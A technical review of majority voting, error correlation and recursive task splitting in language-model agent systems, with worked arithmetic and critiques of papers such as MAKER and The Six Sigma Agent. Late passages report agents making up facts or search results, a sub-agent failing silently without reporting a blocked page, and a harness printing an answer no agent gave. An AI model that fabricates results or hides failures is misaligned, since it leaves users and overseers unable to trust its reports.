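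If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, they would have failed in the same run about three times, but they never did. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that this is only weak evidence about correlation. Gemini's failures were concentrated on one of the seven substances and Qwen's on three, so there was a 4/7 chance that the two models would have no problem substance in common. Even this successful vote was no better than using GPT-5-mini alone. In both experiments, voting protected against choosing a poor model but did not improve on the best one. A developer who has marked a sample of steps in advance, as Meyerson and colleagues did, already knows which model is best.

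Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At the average of 0.77, three forecasts would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. These correlations are a poor guide to voting on steps, though, because some of the error in a forecast comes from the event being unpredictable, and everyone who forecasts that event shares it. For example, two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will have the same error whether or not it happens.

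It is less clear whether choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened more often with models that shared a developer or architecture, and with more accurate models. Li and Hai found no clear effect of belonging to the same family after adjusting for ability and task. In the Colombian test, models of similar ability resembled each other more than models from the same provider did, but the comparison counted all shared answers, including the many right ones that accurate models necessarily share.

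### Ways of making errors less alike

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get different answers. Studies by Qi and colleagues and by Li and Hai show that a temperature of 0.7 did little to vary short verdicts. This fits Aksu's model, in which the samples share p(S), the chance of being right at that step. A higher temperature can help only if it changes that chance, or if it spreads the wrong answers so that none of them gets more votes than the right one. It can also make the language model more likely to err at steps it would otherwise get right.

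Paraphrasing the prompt, which Meyerson and colleagues proposed, addresses the shared cause more directly. None of the studies described here measured whether paraphrases make errors less correlated, but Qi and colleagues ran two similar tests. When a prompt described a voter by a single attribute, such as gender, Claude gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions, even though the order of the candidates alternated. In the other test, new instructions changed Llama's prediction for 338 of the 5,141 voters in the 2020 data, but two runs of the original prompt could differ by as much. Accuracy stayed practically the same.

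Neither test corrected a misunderstanding caused by the prompt. Paraphrasing the prompt is more likely to correct such errors, like the one at step 10,241 of the Hanoi run. The closest method with measured success is LEAD's use of earlier starting points, which also changes the model's input.

Using different models has the best evidence. In addition to the results above, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams that combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. Compared with teams made only of Qwen, the fitted ceiling on the effective number of answers rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the four-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the maths problems. These teams debated before giving their final answers, and the fits measured differences between answers rather than between errors. A weaker member can make a team's answers more varied by giving more wrong ones, so a higher ceiling does not guarantee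 a better vote.

Their results also give a reason to generate votes separately. On the maths problems, agreement among Qwen models rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after they were shown one another's answers. Debate and separate revision led to accuracies within five percentage points of each other, but debate used many more tokens. MAKER generates each sample without access to the others, which avoids this source of correlation.

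A system can also look at the reasoning behind the votes. Yang and colleagues' method finds where the models' chains of reasoning diverge and has another model judge the evidence for each branch. It raised accuracy over majority voting by about three percentage points on average. On the GSM8K problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time. The method depends on at least one model having found the right answer, and the judging model can also make mistakes.

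Checks that rely on different information can do more than extra votes. Under the odds law that gives Aksu's paper its title, a check that accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by β/α. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes five independent checks is then 99.9% likely to be right. Reaching that reliability takes a few dozen calls with checks, but about 1,400 samples with voting alone. However, five checks by the same model may share a mistake, just as five votes may. A program that counts the disks in a position is a better second check, because whatever misled the model does not affect the program.

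### From whole questions to small steps

Errors are likely to be less correlated on small steps. A well-built prompt for a Hanoi move contains everything the model needs, so missing documents and unknown rulings can't cause shared errors as they could in the Colombian test. Many of the errors are copying slips, which can take far more forms than a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, so two samples are less likely to make the same one.

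The evidence on small steps is mixed. The opposite miscounts of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 suggest that mixing models could help, but on a hard step, one model's samples can still mostly give the same wrong answer. The double errors in the million-step run, which stricter red-flagging reduced, also suggest some correlation between errors. No study described here measured γ between different models on steps this small.

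Even for repeated samples, the Hanoi calibration left γ very uncertain. Its result is compatible with a double-failure rate as high as about three in 10,000. At an average error rate of one in 1,000, that would mean a γ of about 0.3 and an effective number of votes of at most 3.3. The successful run suggests that few if any steps had a strongly favoured wrong answer, but it does not establish that γ was low.

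Even a low γ would not guarantee that voting works. Suppose a million-step task has p = 0.999 on every step except one, where the model is always wrong. The correlation between votes is about 0.001, which would allow up to a thousand effective votes, but the task still fails every time because voting cannot correct that one step.

Developers can find steps that the model usually gets wrong by resampling only the steps that failed in a first calibration run. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a run of 10,000 steps produces about ten failures. Drawing 20 more samples at each failed step takes about 200 calls and shows whether the model erred once or usually gets that step wrong. Repeating the whole run takes 10,000 calls and adds only one sample at each failed step.

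## Recursive splitting, where the split itself can be wrong

In the Hanoi and Checkers Jumping tests, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a step. Most large tasks have no predefined steps, so a model has to divide the task, hand out the parts and combine the results. It can divide each part again in the same way, which turns the chain of steps into a tree. Every split and every combination is another answer that may be wrong.

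### The arithmetic of a tree

Take a binary tree of depth 10. One call splits the question in two, further calls split each half, and after ten levels there are 1,024 small questions that a single call can answer. Above these leaves are 1,023 inner nodes, and each makes two decisions: how to split its question, and how to combine the two answers that come back. That makes 3,070 decisions. If each has a success rate of p = 0.99, errors are independent and every decision has to be right, the voting formula gives these results:

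| Margin k | Chance that all 3,070 decisions are right | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 4 in 100 trillion | 3,070 |
| 2 | 73% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 9,400 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 12,500 |

A tree with L levels of splitting has 3 · 2^L − 2 decisions, so each new level roughly doubles the number of decisions but adds only about 0.15 to the required margin. A margin of three keeps the failure rate below 5% up to fourteen levels. A tree is also faster than a chain, because all the nodes on one level can run at once. The example needs 21 rounds of calls: ten to split, one to answer the leaves and ten to combine.

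Splitting is probably harder than answering a small question. Suppose p is only 0.7 for the splits and still 0.99 for everything else. Requiring a margin of twelve on each split, which would take about 30 samples, would give the whole tree a 96% chance of success. The system can work with a mediocre splitter, as long as the right split is more common than any wrong one.

These figures assume that the system settles each split by a vote before working on the halves. If it instead asked every sub-question three times and let each call build its own subtree, the tree would have 6^10, or about 60 million, leaves rather than 1,024. The same multiplication made von Neumann's first construction impractical. Building three complete trees and voting only on their final answers would just triple the number of calls, and the three trees could start from different splits.

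### MAKER's test on multiplication

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at voting on splits with a version of MAKER that multiplies long numbers. Long multiplication is hard for a language model to do in one pass but easy to split into parts. For example, 34,567 × 89,012 equals 34,567 × 89,000 plus 34,567 × 12.

The system has four kinds of agent, all of them gpt-4.1-mini. Decomposition agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and a second kind of agent votes on these proposals. Problem solvers answer the questions at the bottom of the tree, and a fourth kind votes on candidate solutions. The first candidate to reach a set number of votes wins, and if none does, the system takes the one with the most. The number of candidates is one less than twice the votes needed, so there are five if three votes win. The system stops splitting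 when the winning proposal lacks two usable parts or a combining rule, or when the tree reaches its depth limit, five in this test.

Accuracy rose with the number of votes. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication problem and reached the 95% target on six-digit ones. Meyerson and colleagues plot a single agent's success rate on the same graph but do not give the figure or the number of problems, so the size and certainty of the gain are unclear. The method also takes considerable computation. If every branch splits five times, one multiplication involves 94 decisions. Each decision requires five candidates and at least three votes, for a total of at least 752 calls.

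Multiplication is also an easy test of splitting, because schoolbooks explain how to break it up and the model could recall a method instead of having to find one. And because every kind of decision got the same number of votes, the results do not show how much voting on splits helped and how much voting on answers did.

Separate voters are useful because a question can have many sound splits, and counting identical answers would divide the votes among them. Suppose sixteen sound splits each appear in 5% of samples and one flawed split appears in 20%. The flawed split would win as the most common answer, even though 80% of the samples are sound. Agents that compare the proposals can vote for any sound one.

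Voters choosing from a pool of candidate splits can pick a correct one even when most candidates are wrong. If each proposal has a 40% chance of being correct, ordinary voting makes a correct result less likely, but a pool of five candidates contains at least one correct split 92% of the time. The voters may find it if judging a split is easier than proposing one. In the other 8% of cases, more votes on the same pool cannot help. The voters and proposers are also the same model, so the voters may miss a flaw that most proposers overlook.

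### A bad split that most samples prefer

A training question in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) can illustrate how a natural split goes wrong. The model must count the sections of a document that have more sentences with a proper noun than without. An obvious plan is to cut the document into equal ranges, ask for the number of such sections in each, and add up the results. Suppose a cut falls in the middle of a section that has ten sentences with a proper noun and eight without, leaving five and four on each side. The leaves on both sides count the section, so the total is one too high. Every leaf has answered correctly, the addition is correct, and the votes at every one of these steps may be unanimous. Only a different split would have helped, such as one that cuts between sections or, where a section is incomplete, asks how many sentences have a proper noun and how many don't.

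The same paper reports that models are poor at splitting tasks without training. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the base version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delegated only sporadically. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document themselves, and sometimes they passed the original question to a sub-agent unchanged. Opus 4.6 did slightly better. Passing on the same question adds a level to the tree without making the task easier. If a model usually does this, voting among its samples will tend to select the same mistake.

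*Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results for systems in which a model inspects a long input and sends parts of the work to further calls. The first split mattered for the final result, but the models often recovered from a wrong one. Putting examples of splitting into the prompt improved both the first split and overall performance, even when the examples had nothing to do with the task. A better prompt raises p, which extra votes cannot do. Recovery, though, depends on the model detecting that its first split has failed and being able to try another. A system that votes once on a split and then keeps it cannot recover this way.

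Some tasks may have no good split. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) concludes that the benefit of delegating varies with how the parts of a task depend on each other. On tightly coupled tasks, its method had little advantage over a single agent, and neither more agents nor deeper recursion reliably helped. Voters who have to choose among five splits will choose one even if it would be better not to split, so the candidates should include "answer this directly".

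### Information that every voter lacks

Unlike a Hanoi prompt, a sub-question in a tree may not contain everything the model needs. The parent has to decide what the child will need before any of the child's work is done. If the parent leaves something out, every sample for that sub-question lacks it.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, measured how often this happens in one system, where a coordinating model writes a free-text brief for a coding sub-agent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the brief lost a detail that the code needed. The true rate may be higher, because the audit counted details that arrived too late as coding errors. One task was to build a program that reviews contracts for compliance. The brief replaced the name of the field containing the file with an ellipsis. The code tried three plausible names, all wrong, so the program never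 read the contract.

More samples from the coding agent would have produced more guesses, and a vote would have chosen the most plausible one. Voting on the brief might help if omissions were random, since most briefs would then contain the missing name. But all 29 losses concerned the attachment, one of only two details the audit checked, which suggests that the coordinator tends to drop the same thing. A more dependable remedy is to give the sub-agent the original specification along with the brief. However, this lengthens the prompt, and short prompts are part of what makes atomic decomposition reliable.

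Information can also get lost when results are passed back up to the model that delegated the task. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a search system in which one model delegated a lookup of GDP growth on the World Bank's website to another. The second model could not open the page because the site did not allow bots, and it did not report this. The first model kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

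### How much reaches the top

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) calculates how many findings made at the leaves of a tree survive to the final answer. Each inner node summarizes the items it receives from its b children, and each item survives the summary with probability r(b). If r(b) = 1/b, then on average exactly one finding reaches the top, whatever the size or shape of the tree.

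If an item's chance of survival falls more slowly, as C · b^(−a), a tree with N leaves and L equal tiers delivers

C^L · N^(1 − a)

findings on average. The part that depends on N is the same for every such tree, and each tier multiplies the result by C, which cannot be more than one. Dividing the work into smaller contexts therefore never increases the number of findings that arrive.

He estimated a as 0.34 and C as 0.571 from the logs of 600 runs by a research agent. He also estimated, from another 1,012 logs, that about one brief in sixteen sends an agent off target. With both losses included, two tiers deliver 53.6% of what a single agent would, three tiers 28.7% and four tiers 15.4%.

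When a search returned two results, the agent carried each forward about half the time (50.4%). In a binary tree with ten levels of summaries, losses at that rate would leave about one of 1,024 findings. But these agents were free to ignore search results they didn't need, and He acknowledges that his estimate counts these as losses. A call that is given two partial products and told to add them probably won't drop one. The estimate is more relevant to research tasks, where each summary has to compress what it receives.

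Majority voting does little to prevent omissions of this kind. If each of three summaries independently includes a fact half the time, a majority of them will also include it half the time. Keeping everything that appears in at least one summary would preserve the fact 87.5% of the time, but would also include more false items.

He's argument for depth is that the top agent keeps its context for the whole task, so a wrong item stays there. If each item is wrong with probability ε, a single agent that takes in all N findings has a (1 − ε)^N chance of receiving no wrong ones. With L tiers, the top agent receives only N^(1/L) summaries. For 10,000 findings and ε = 2%, its chance of receiving no wrong items is practically zero with one tier, 13% with two and 65% with three. Weighing this against the lost findings, He puts the best depth at three tiers for a task of that size, and at only nine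 for 10^16 findings.

This benefit depends on the formula's assumption that a summary has the same chance of being wrong as a single finding, even though the summary may depend on hundreds of findings. The assumption is realistic only if the lower tiers catch most errors, and the tree structure alone does not catch them. As He points out, the inputs to a gate in a noisy circuit can be copies of one signal, whereas the children in a tree of agents work on different sub-questions and so provide no redundancy. Voting at each node would add that redundancy.

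*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for deeper trees. In its analysis, recursion to a fixed depth has no advantage over a single context, while unlimited depth gives exponentially greater computational power. It also notes that each call returns only its result, so mistakes in the discarded reasoning cannot mislead other calls, though a wrong result still can. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because one describes what trees can compute and the other what they lose in summaries. Little practical experience is available to decide between them. Of the 7,244 coding sessions that He examined, 7.8% used a sub-agent, and no sub-agent started another.

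### Networks of claims and checkers

Redundancy can also come from overlapping checks. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse such checks with methods from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over unreliable channels. They treat a task as a set of true-or-false claims, with checkers that each test a small group of claims. In their model, an agent may abstain, a checker may return no result, and a message may get lost, but everything that arrives is correct.

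Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik illustrate the model with a four-step proof that has a mistake in step 3. The agents assigned to steps 1 and 2 confirm them, and those assigned to steps 3 and 4 abstain. A checker covering steps 1 and 4 passes both, which confirms step 4. Another covers steps 1 to 3 and reports a failure. Since steps 1 and 2 are known to be right, the mistake must be in step 3. If the agent for step 2 had also abstained, the failed check would not have shown whether the mistake was in step 2 or step 3, and further rounds of messages would not have helped. They prove that adding suitable checks removes all such deadlocks up to a chosen size.

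For large networks with few short loops, they also prove that a recursive formula predicts the share of claims left unresolved. In simulations, short loops raised that share to as much as 4.7 times the prediction. When the failure rates added up to the same total, 33% of the claims stayed unresolved if the extra failures were lost messages, compared with 15% if they were checkers that gave no result. In that example, better hand-offs would help more than better checkers.

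The theory excludes confidently wrong answers and failures that agents share, so it doesn't cover a bad split that most samples prefer or a sub-agent's confident guess at a missing detail. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite MAKER as an example of cross-checking, but they call the resemblance structural because MAKER votes among random samples and does not deduce which claims must be true.

The model does cover an agent that reports missing context, because such a report counts as an abstention. A voting system could likewise accept "the prompt does not contain this" as an answer and send the question back to the parent if that answer wins. The coding agent in the contract example could then have given that answer instead of guessing the field's name.

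### What this implies for HCH

Errors can also compound in HCH, the imagined tree of people who pass sub-questions to copies of themselves. Its inventor, Paul Christiano, proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. Three members discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and all three mark the proposals they approve of. The system then picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each member independently goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that at least two do is about 3ε², so an error rate of 1% could fall to about 0.03%. This is the best case, in which two sound members always recognise a good answer. Christiano also assumes that a member's risk of failure is small on every question, and treats questions on which members usually fail as a separate problem.

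Under that assumption, voting can keep small errors from ruining a large tree. The tree of 1,048,575 members described earlier involves about 1.6 million decisions. At p = 0.99 and a margin of four, all of them are right 98.4% of the time, with about four times as many calls as without voting. A real tree may also reach the right result despite a mistake, because a member who receives an implausible answer can ask again or divide the question differently.

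One argument against voting is that it fails on decisions where the most common answer is wrong. Suppose this is true of one decision in 1,000, scattered at random through the depth-10 tree. The chance that none of the tree's 3,070 decisions is one of these is 0.999^3,070, or about 5%. If every decision has to be right, no voting margin can raise the tree's success rate above that. Errors still compound, but the rate that matters is now the share of these decisions, not the error rate of a single answer. Copies of one person are especially prone to this problem because they have the same blind spots and receive the same incomplete sub-question.

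HCH is also meant for questions that no single member could answer, and finding a sound split for these may take a rare insight that most copies miss. Voters who can recognise a good split would still help, as the multiplication test was designed to allow. Members could also answer the same question using two different splits and compare the results, which would expose some bad splits that repeated votes confirm. Both remedies require someone to propose a sound split.

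Voting therefore removes the objection that small random errors compound, but not the objection that the model may misjudge how to split a problem. The second objection's seriousness depends on how often the model's preferred split is wrong on difficult questions, which none of the experiments described here measured. Multiplication provides little evidence about this because sound ways to split it are standard textbook material.

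## Tests on tasks closer to ordinary work

Office tasks are harder to split and vote on than Hanoi. A step may need facts from several earlier steps, and two correct answers may look different. Tests on such tasks are also far smaller than the million-step run. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, a 2025 survey, found that researchers test methods of this kind on many different benchmarks and models, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

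### How finely to split a tax decision

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, measured how the number of workers sharing a value-added tax decision affects accuracy. The seller normally charges this tax, but on many sales between businesses in different EU countries the buyer accounts for it instead, under a "reverse charge". Santos divided each decision into five subtasks: classify the goods or services, find the country whose rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide who owes the tax and how much. These were shared among one, two, three or five workers, all running the same model. An ordinary program passed records between them, checked the format and retried failures. For comparison, a single agent handled the whole case without that program.

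The test used 40 invented cases with rules modelled on EU law, and each setup handled every case five times. A decision counted as correct only if all its fields matched the answer from a rule-based program.

| Setup | Correct decisions | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 11,899 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 |
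| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 |

The finest split, which is closest to atomic decomposition, cost the most and did worse than two or three workers, but 40 cases are too few to establish that it is worse. None of Santos's planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Santos estimates that a firm result would need about 90 cases. A single agent with a longer prompt used nearly as many tokens as two workers and got 76.5% right, but the difference between its score and theirs could also be due to chance.

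Splitting the task among more workers changed where the errors began. With one worker, the first error in 23 of the 56 wrong decisions was in the choice of country. With two workers, none of the wrong decisions began there. With five, the first error in 39 of the 46 wrong decisions was in the last subtask, where one worker had to combine records that others had written.

When splitting the task for an early version of the test, Santos also left the invoice amounts out of what the last worker was meant to receive, so it got them only if an earlier worker happened to copy them into a record. With two workers, the cases that needed these amounts failed every time, and more votes from the last worker would not have helped. Santos corrected the mistake and ran the main test again.

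Santos did not test voting, but the five repeats allow a rough estimate of how much it could help. The confidence intervals around the accuracy figures are wider than 200 independent runs would produce, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between runs of the same case. At that correlation, five runs are equivalent to about two independent ones.

Cost is another reason not to split short tasks. According to He, a research agent's token bill grows with the number of rounds to the power of 1.39, so twice as many rounds cost about 2.6 times as much. Splitting the work slows this growth but loses some of the findings. For the same money, He calculates, two tiers of agents deliver more findings than one agent only when a task needs more than about 400 findings. A tax decision with five subtasks is far smaller. In practice, agents do not seem to take this tradeoff into account as they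 work. Across 743,819 tool calls from production systems, they were no more likely to delegate as their context filled.

### A claim of 3.4 defects per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for voting on office work. It reports 3.4 wrong actions per million, compared with 50,000 for GPT-4o-mini alone. The authors work at Lyzr, which sells AI agents, and named their system after a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a task into small actions and has five model calls do each one. It groups similar answers and chooses one from the largest group, drawing up to thirteen answers if the first five are too divided. The authors describe its use on financial documents, customer support tickets and contracts, with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash as the voters.

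They calculated this rate rather than observing it. According to their appendix, the figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes that the voters err independently. They do not report the number of test cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.4 per million, they would have needed to observe about 880,000 actions without an error. Their workflows had six to eight actions each, so they would have needed at least 110,000 workflows.

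The reported figures also differ from what the formula gives at an error rate of 5% per answer:

| Votes per action | Reported defects per million | Binomial formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Thirteen is the smallest odd number of votes that meets the Six Sigma target under the formula, so the 3.4 figure appears to be the target rather than a result.

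More seriously, the system rarely takes thirteen votes. Under the published algorithm, it accepts any answer that gets 60% of the votes, or three of the first five. If three of those five samples make the same mistake, the system accepts it and stops sampling. In the worst case, where all wrong answers agree, the error rate stays at 1,158 per million. Patel and colleagues write elsewhere that a 3–2 split leads to further votes. Even under that rule, a wrong answer with four or five of the first five votes would pass, about 30 times per million.

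They also report that about 11% of actions needed extra votes. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, fewer than three of five answers would agree in at most 0.12% of cases, and splits of 3–2 or worse would occur in about 2.3%. One of their case studies describes extra votes after a 4–1 split, but if every split of 4–1 or worse led to more votes, the figure would be about 23%. None of these thresholds would produce 11%. Some actions may have been much harder than others, or the system may have put correct answers with different wordings into different groups.

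The independence assumption matters most. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between errors of models from different families at 0.08. In their formula for correlated errors, all voters share one outcome with that probability and otherwise err independently. Since each voter is wrong 5% of the time, the system is wrong at least 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of the time, or 4,000 times per million, which is more than a thousand times the claimed rate. By the same formula, a system with thirteen votes can tolerate a correlation of at most about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues report a limit of 0.99 because they rearranged the formula incorrectly.

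A fall from 50,000 errors per million to 4,000 would still be a large improvement, and the system may well achieve something like it. But it would probably not be cheap, because five calls to a model at a fifth of the price cost as much as one call to the more expensive model, and the extra votes add about 18% to the cost. The paper's claimed 80% saving is relative to expensive reasoning models.

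### Correct answers that do not match

A vote can count two answers as equal only if the system recognises that they are. *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper on combining several model calls, compares voting with a single answer on four tests, all using Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also tries drawing three answers and keeping the one that does best on a check. The check runs or validates the answer for programs and function calls, and uses another model call to judge it for maths.

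| Test | Problems | Single answer | Majority vote | Best of three, chosen by a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 83.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30 | 70.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 500 | 76.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% |
| BFCL-SP (function calls) | 400 | 81.8% | 82.3% | 84.0% |

Voting added 2.0 points on the programs and 0.5 on the function calls, where the model must choose a function and fill in its inputs. Yang and colleagues explain that voting is unreliable when correct answers can take many forms. Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. One correct program uses Python's built-in function, another goes through the list item by item, and a third sorts the list and takes the last item. If seven of ten samples are correct but all different, and the other three are the same wrong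 program, the wrong program wins by three votes to one. On MBPP, accuracy with voting never rose much above 78% at any token budget they tried.

A simple remedy for programs is to run all the candidates on the same inputs and treat those with identical outputs as the same answer. The seven correct programs would then win by seven votes to three.

The fall on AIME must have another cause, because all its answers are whole numbers, so correct answers always match. Yang and colleagues attribute it to problems that the model solves less than half the time, where voting tends to choose a wrong answer. This is plausible, but the number of correct answers fell only from 21 to 17, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

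Prose answers are harder to compare because they can't be run like code. *From weeks to a day*, Airbnb's account of how it evaluates language models, reports that about three-quarters of the references a model generated differed between runs on identical inputs. Exact matching would treat nearly all such answers as different.

Patel and colleagues match answers by meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system groups answers with a similarity of at least 0.85, and a language model then picks the best answer from the largest group. This is meant to group "$5M" with "$5,000,000", but it can also group answers that should be kept apart. "The liability cap applies" and "the liability cap does not apply" have similar wording but opposite meanings, and two invoice totals may differ by only one digit. Two quite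 different answers can also end up in the same group if each resembles a third.

When a winning group contains both right and wrong answers, the single call that picks from the group decides between them, not the vote. If 1% of winning groups were mixed and that call chose wrongly in 5% of them, this alone would cause 500 errors per million groups. Neither Patel and colleagues nor the other studies described here measured how often mixed groups occur.

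A safer approach is to ask for answers in a form that a program can compare. Santos's tax workers had to fill in fixed fields, such as the country, the rate and who pays. Two correct decisions then match even if the reasoning behind them differs. This works only where someone can list the possible answers or fields in advance.

### Correcting a record and withholding it

A system can make its output more accurate in two ways. It can replace wrong answers with right ones, or it can hold back the answers it doubts. Suppose a model fills in 1,000 records and gets 900 right:

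| Method | Records released | Correct records released | Accuracy of released records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Withhold 80 wrong records and 50 right ones | 870 | 850 | 97.7% |
| Correct 80 wrong records | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |

Accuracy improves by nearly the same amount in both cases. But withholding leaves 130 records for a person to complete, and the system delivers fewer correct records than it did without the check.

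InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* benchmarks six methods for making model output more reliable. Voting and self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer, only withheld doubtful records and did not recover any accuracy. The number of correct records depended on the first step, where the model extracted the information. InfoQ therefore recommends measuring the yield of correct records as well as accuracy, and improving the extraction before adding checks.

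This result makes sense if the right answer was rarely the most common one. Disagreement among the samples would then show which records were doubtful, but voting would rarely correct them. On GSM8K, however, voting corrected at least some mistakes, since it raised accuracy by nearly three points with every question answered.

Withholding works better for separate records than for long chains. An accounts department can process 990 invoices and pass the other ten to a person, but in a chain, a withheld step stops everything that depends on it. If a system withheld 1% of steps at random, a person would have to intervene about ten times in a chain of 1,000 steps. MAKER avoids this problem by drawing a new answer whenever it red-flags one.

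Users may want an interruption at a few important steps. In one of Patel and colleagues' case studies, a support ticket reported a security vulnerability, and the first five votes split 3–2 on whether it was critical. Four more votes brought the count to 6–3 for critical, but the disagreement also prompted a review by a person.

### Tests, lookups and other direct checks

On every test in Yang and colleagues' table, using a check to choose among three answers did better than voting. The advantage was at most 1.7 points except on the tiny AIME test, and all the differences could be due to chance.

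If each of the three sampled programs had an independent 76% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 98.6% of the time. The actual score was only 78.4%, which suggests that the three samples usually failed on the same problems, although the check may also have missed some correct programs. The method worked much better with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose score on the same problems rose from 88.8% to 97.0%. Gemini-3.5-Flash's score rose only from 93.0% to 93.8%.

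The quality of the check also matters. On GSM8K, the model that judged the answers accepted 86.6% of the correct ones, and 94.0% of the answers it accepted were correct. If the answers it judged were correct as often as single samples, it accepted about 28% of the wrong ones. With a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using this check to choose from three answers scored 83.8%, slightly below the 84.2% for a single answer.

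A check is more useful when the system uses it to repair answers as well as to choose between them. In the full method by Yang and colleagues, three calls with different instructions each write a program. The system runs the programs, asks a reviewer to explain what went wrong, and makes up to three rounds of repairs. This method solved 84.6% of the MBPP problems, against 78.0% for voting. About 5.5% of its correct programs, or roughly 23, solved problems on which all three first attempts had failed, so voting among those attempts could not have solved them. Unlike another sample from the same prompt, an error message gives the model information that it did not have when it wrote the program.

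Checks on format alone offer much less protection. Santos replaced one record in each tax case with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 40.5% with one worker, from 83.0% to 34.5% with two or three, and from 77.0% to 31.0% with five. Most cases still passed the format and consistency checks. In about 78% of cases the system later replaced the false record, but other workers might already have used it, and the new record could also be wrong. A system should therefore finish voting on or checking a result before passing it on, as MAKER does.

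The best score in the tax test was an accidental result of the test's design. When Santos made the first call time out, the setup with one worker got 88.0% of cases right, compared with 72.0% normally, and used about 2.9 times as many tokens. Santos attributes the improvement to the system making several complete attempts and keeping one that passed its checks. This needs a proper test, ideally against a vote among three complete attempts, which would use about the same number of tokens.

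Some steps do not need a model. Microsoft (2026) describes a pipeline in which ordinary code first copies all the known fields from the source data into the output. An automatic test can then confirm that each copied field is identical to the original. In InfoQ's benchmark, fixed checks by a program did better than paid models, and InfoQ recommends replacing generated answers with lookups where possible.

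### Where errors enter long runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to see which steps most need protection. Most of the tasks were questions that required research. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded where the error that led to the failure first appeared.

Half of these errors appeared in the first 18% of the run, which is a reason to use more votes on early decisions. In 42% of the runs, the first error was a wrong decision the agent made despite having enough information, and in 26% an agent had made up something, such as a fact or a search result. Whether voting would help depends on how often the model makes the same decision when it tries again, which the study cannot show because it examined each run only once.

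In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Claude judged that an independent reviewer who read this evidence could have caught the error in 74% of all the runs. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. These are estimates by one model, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the proposed remedies. As a partial check, they compared the recorded origins of the errors with the steps people had marked as decisive. The two were within one step in 59% of cases.

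There was also a failure that no vote among agents could have prevented. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these runs, the program around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The theory of voting assumes that this program is practically free of errors, so people who use voting also have to make sure that the program is reliable.

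### Actions that cannot be taken back

A wrong sample in the Hanoi run was only text, and the system could ignore it, but an agent that does office work may send a payment, delete a file or write to a customer. Voting is still possible if the samples are proposals. The system asks the model for an action several times, without giving it access to the tools, and counts the answers as votes. A program then carries out the winning action once.

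The order of voting and acting matters, because five agents with access to a payment system might pay the same bill five times if each acts before the vote. Patel and colleagues run each action several times and say that agents with tools use protocols to make repeated requests safe. Such a protocol usually attaches an identifier to a request so the receiving service can ignore a second copy. Wang and colleagues point out that this can fail with language models. A model writes the request afresh each time, so a repeat may differ from the original. An identifier that depends on the request's content may then no longer match.

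To avoid this, the program could create one identifier for the step before any model call, save the winning request, and send exactly the same text if it has to try again. If the connection failed after the first attempt, the program would still need to find out what had happened. Only the payment service's records can show that, and more votes from a model that has not seen them would be guesses.

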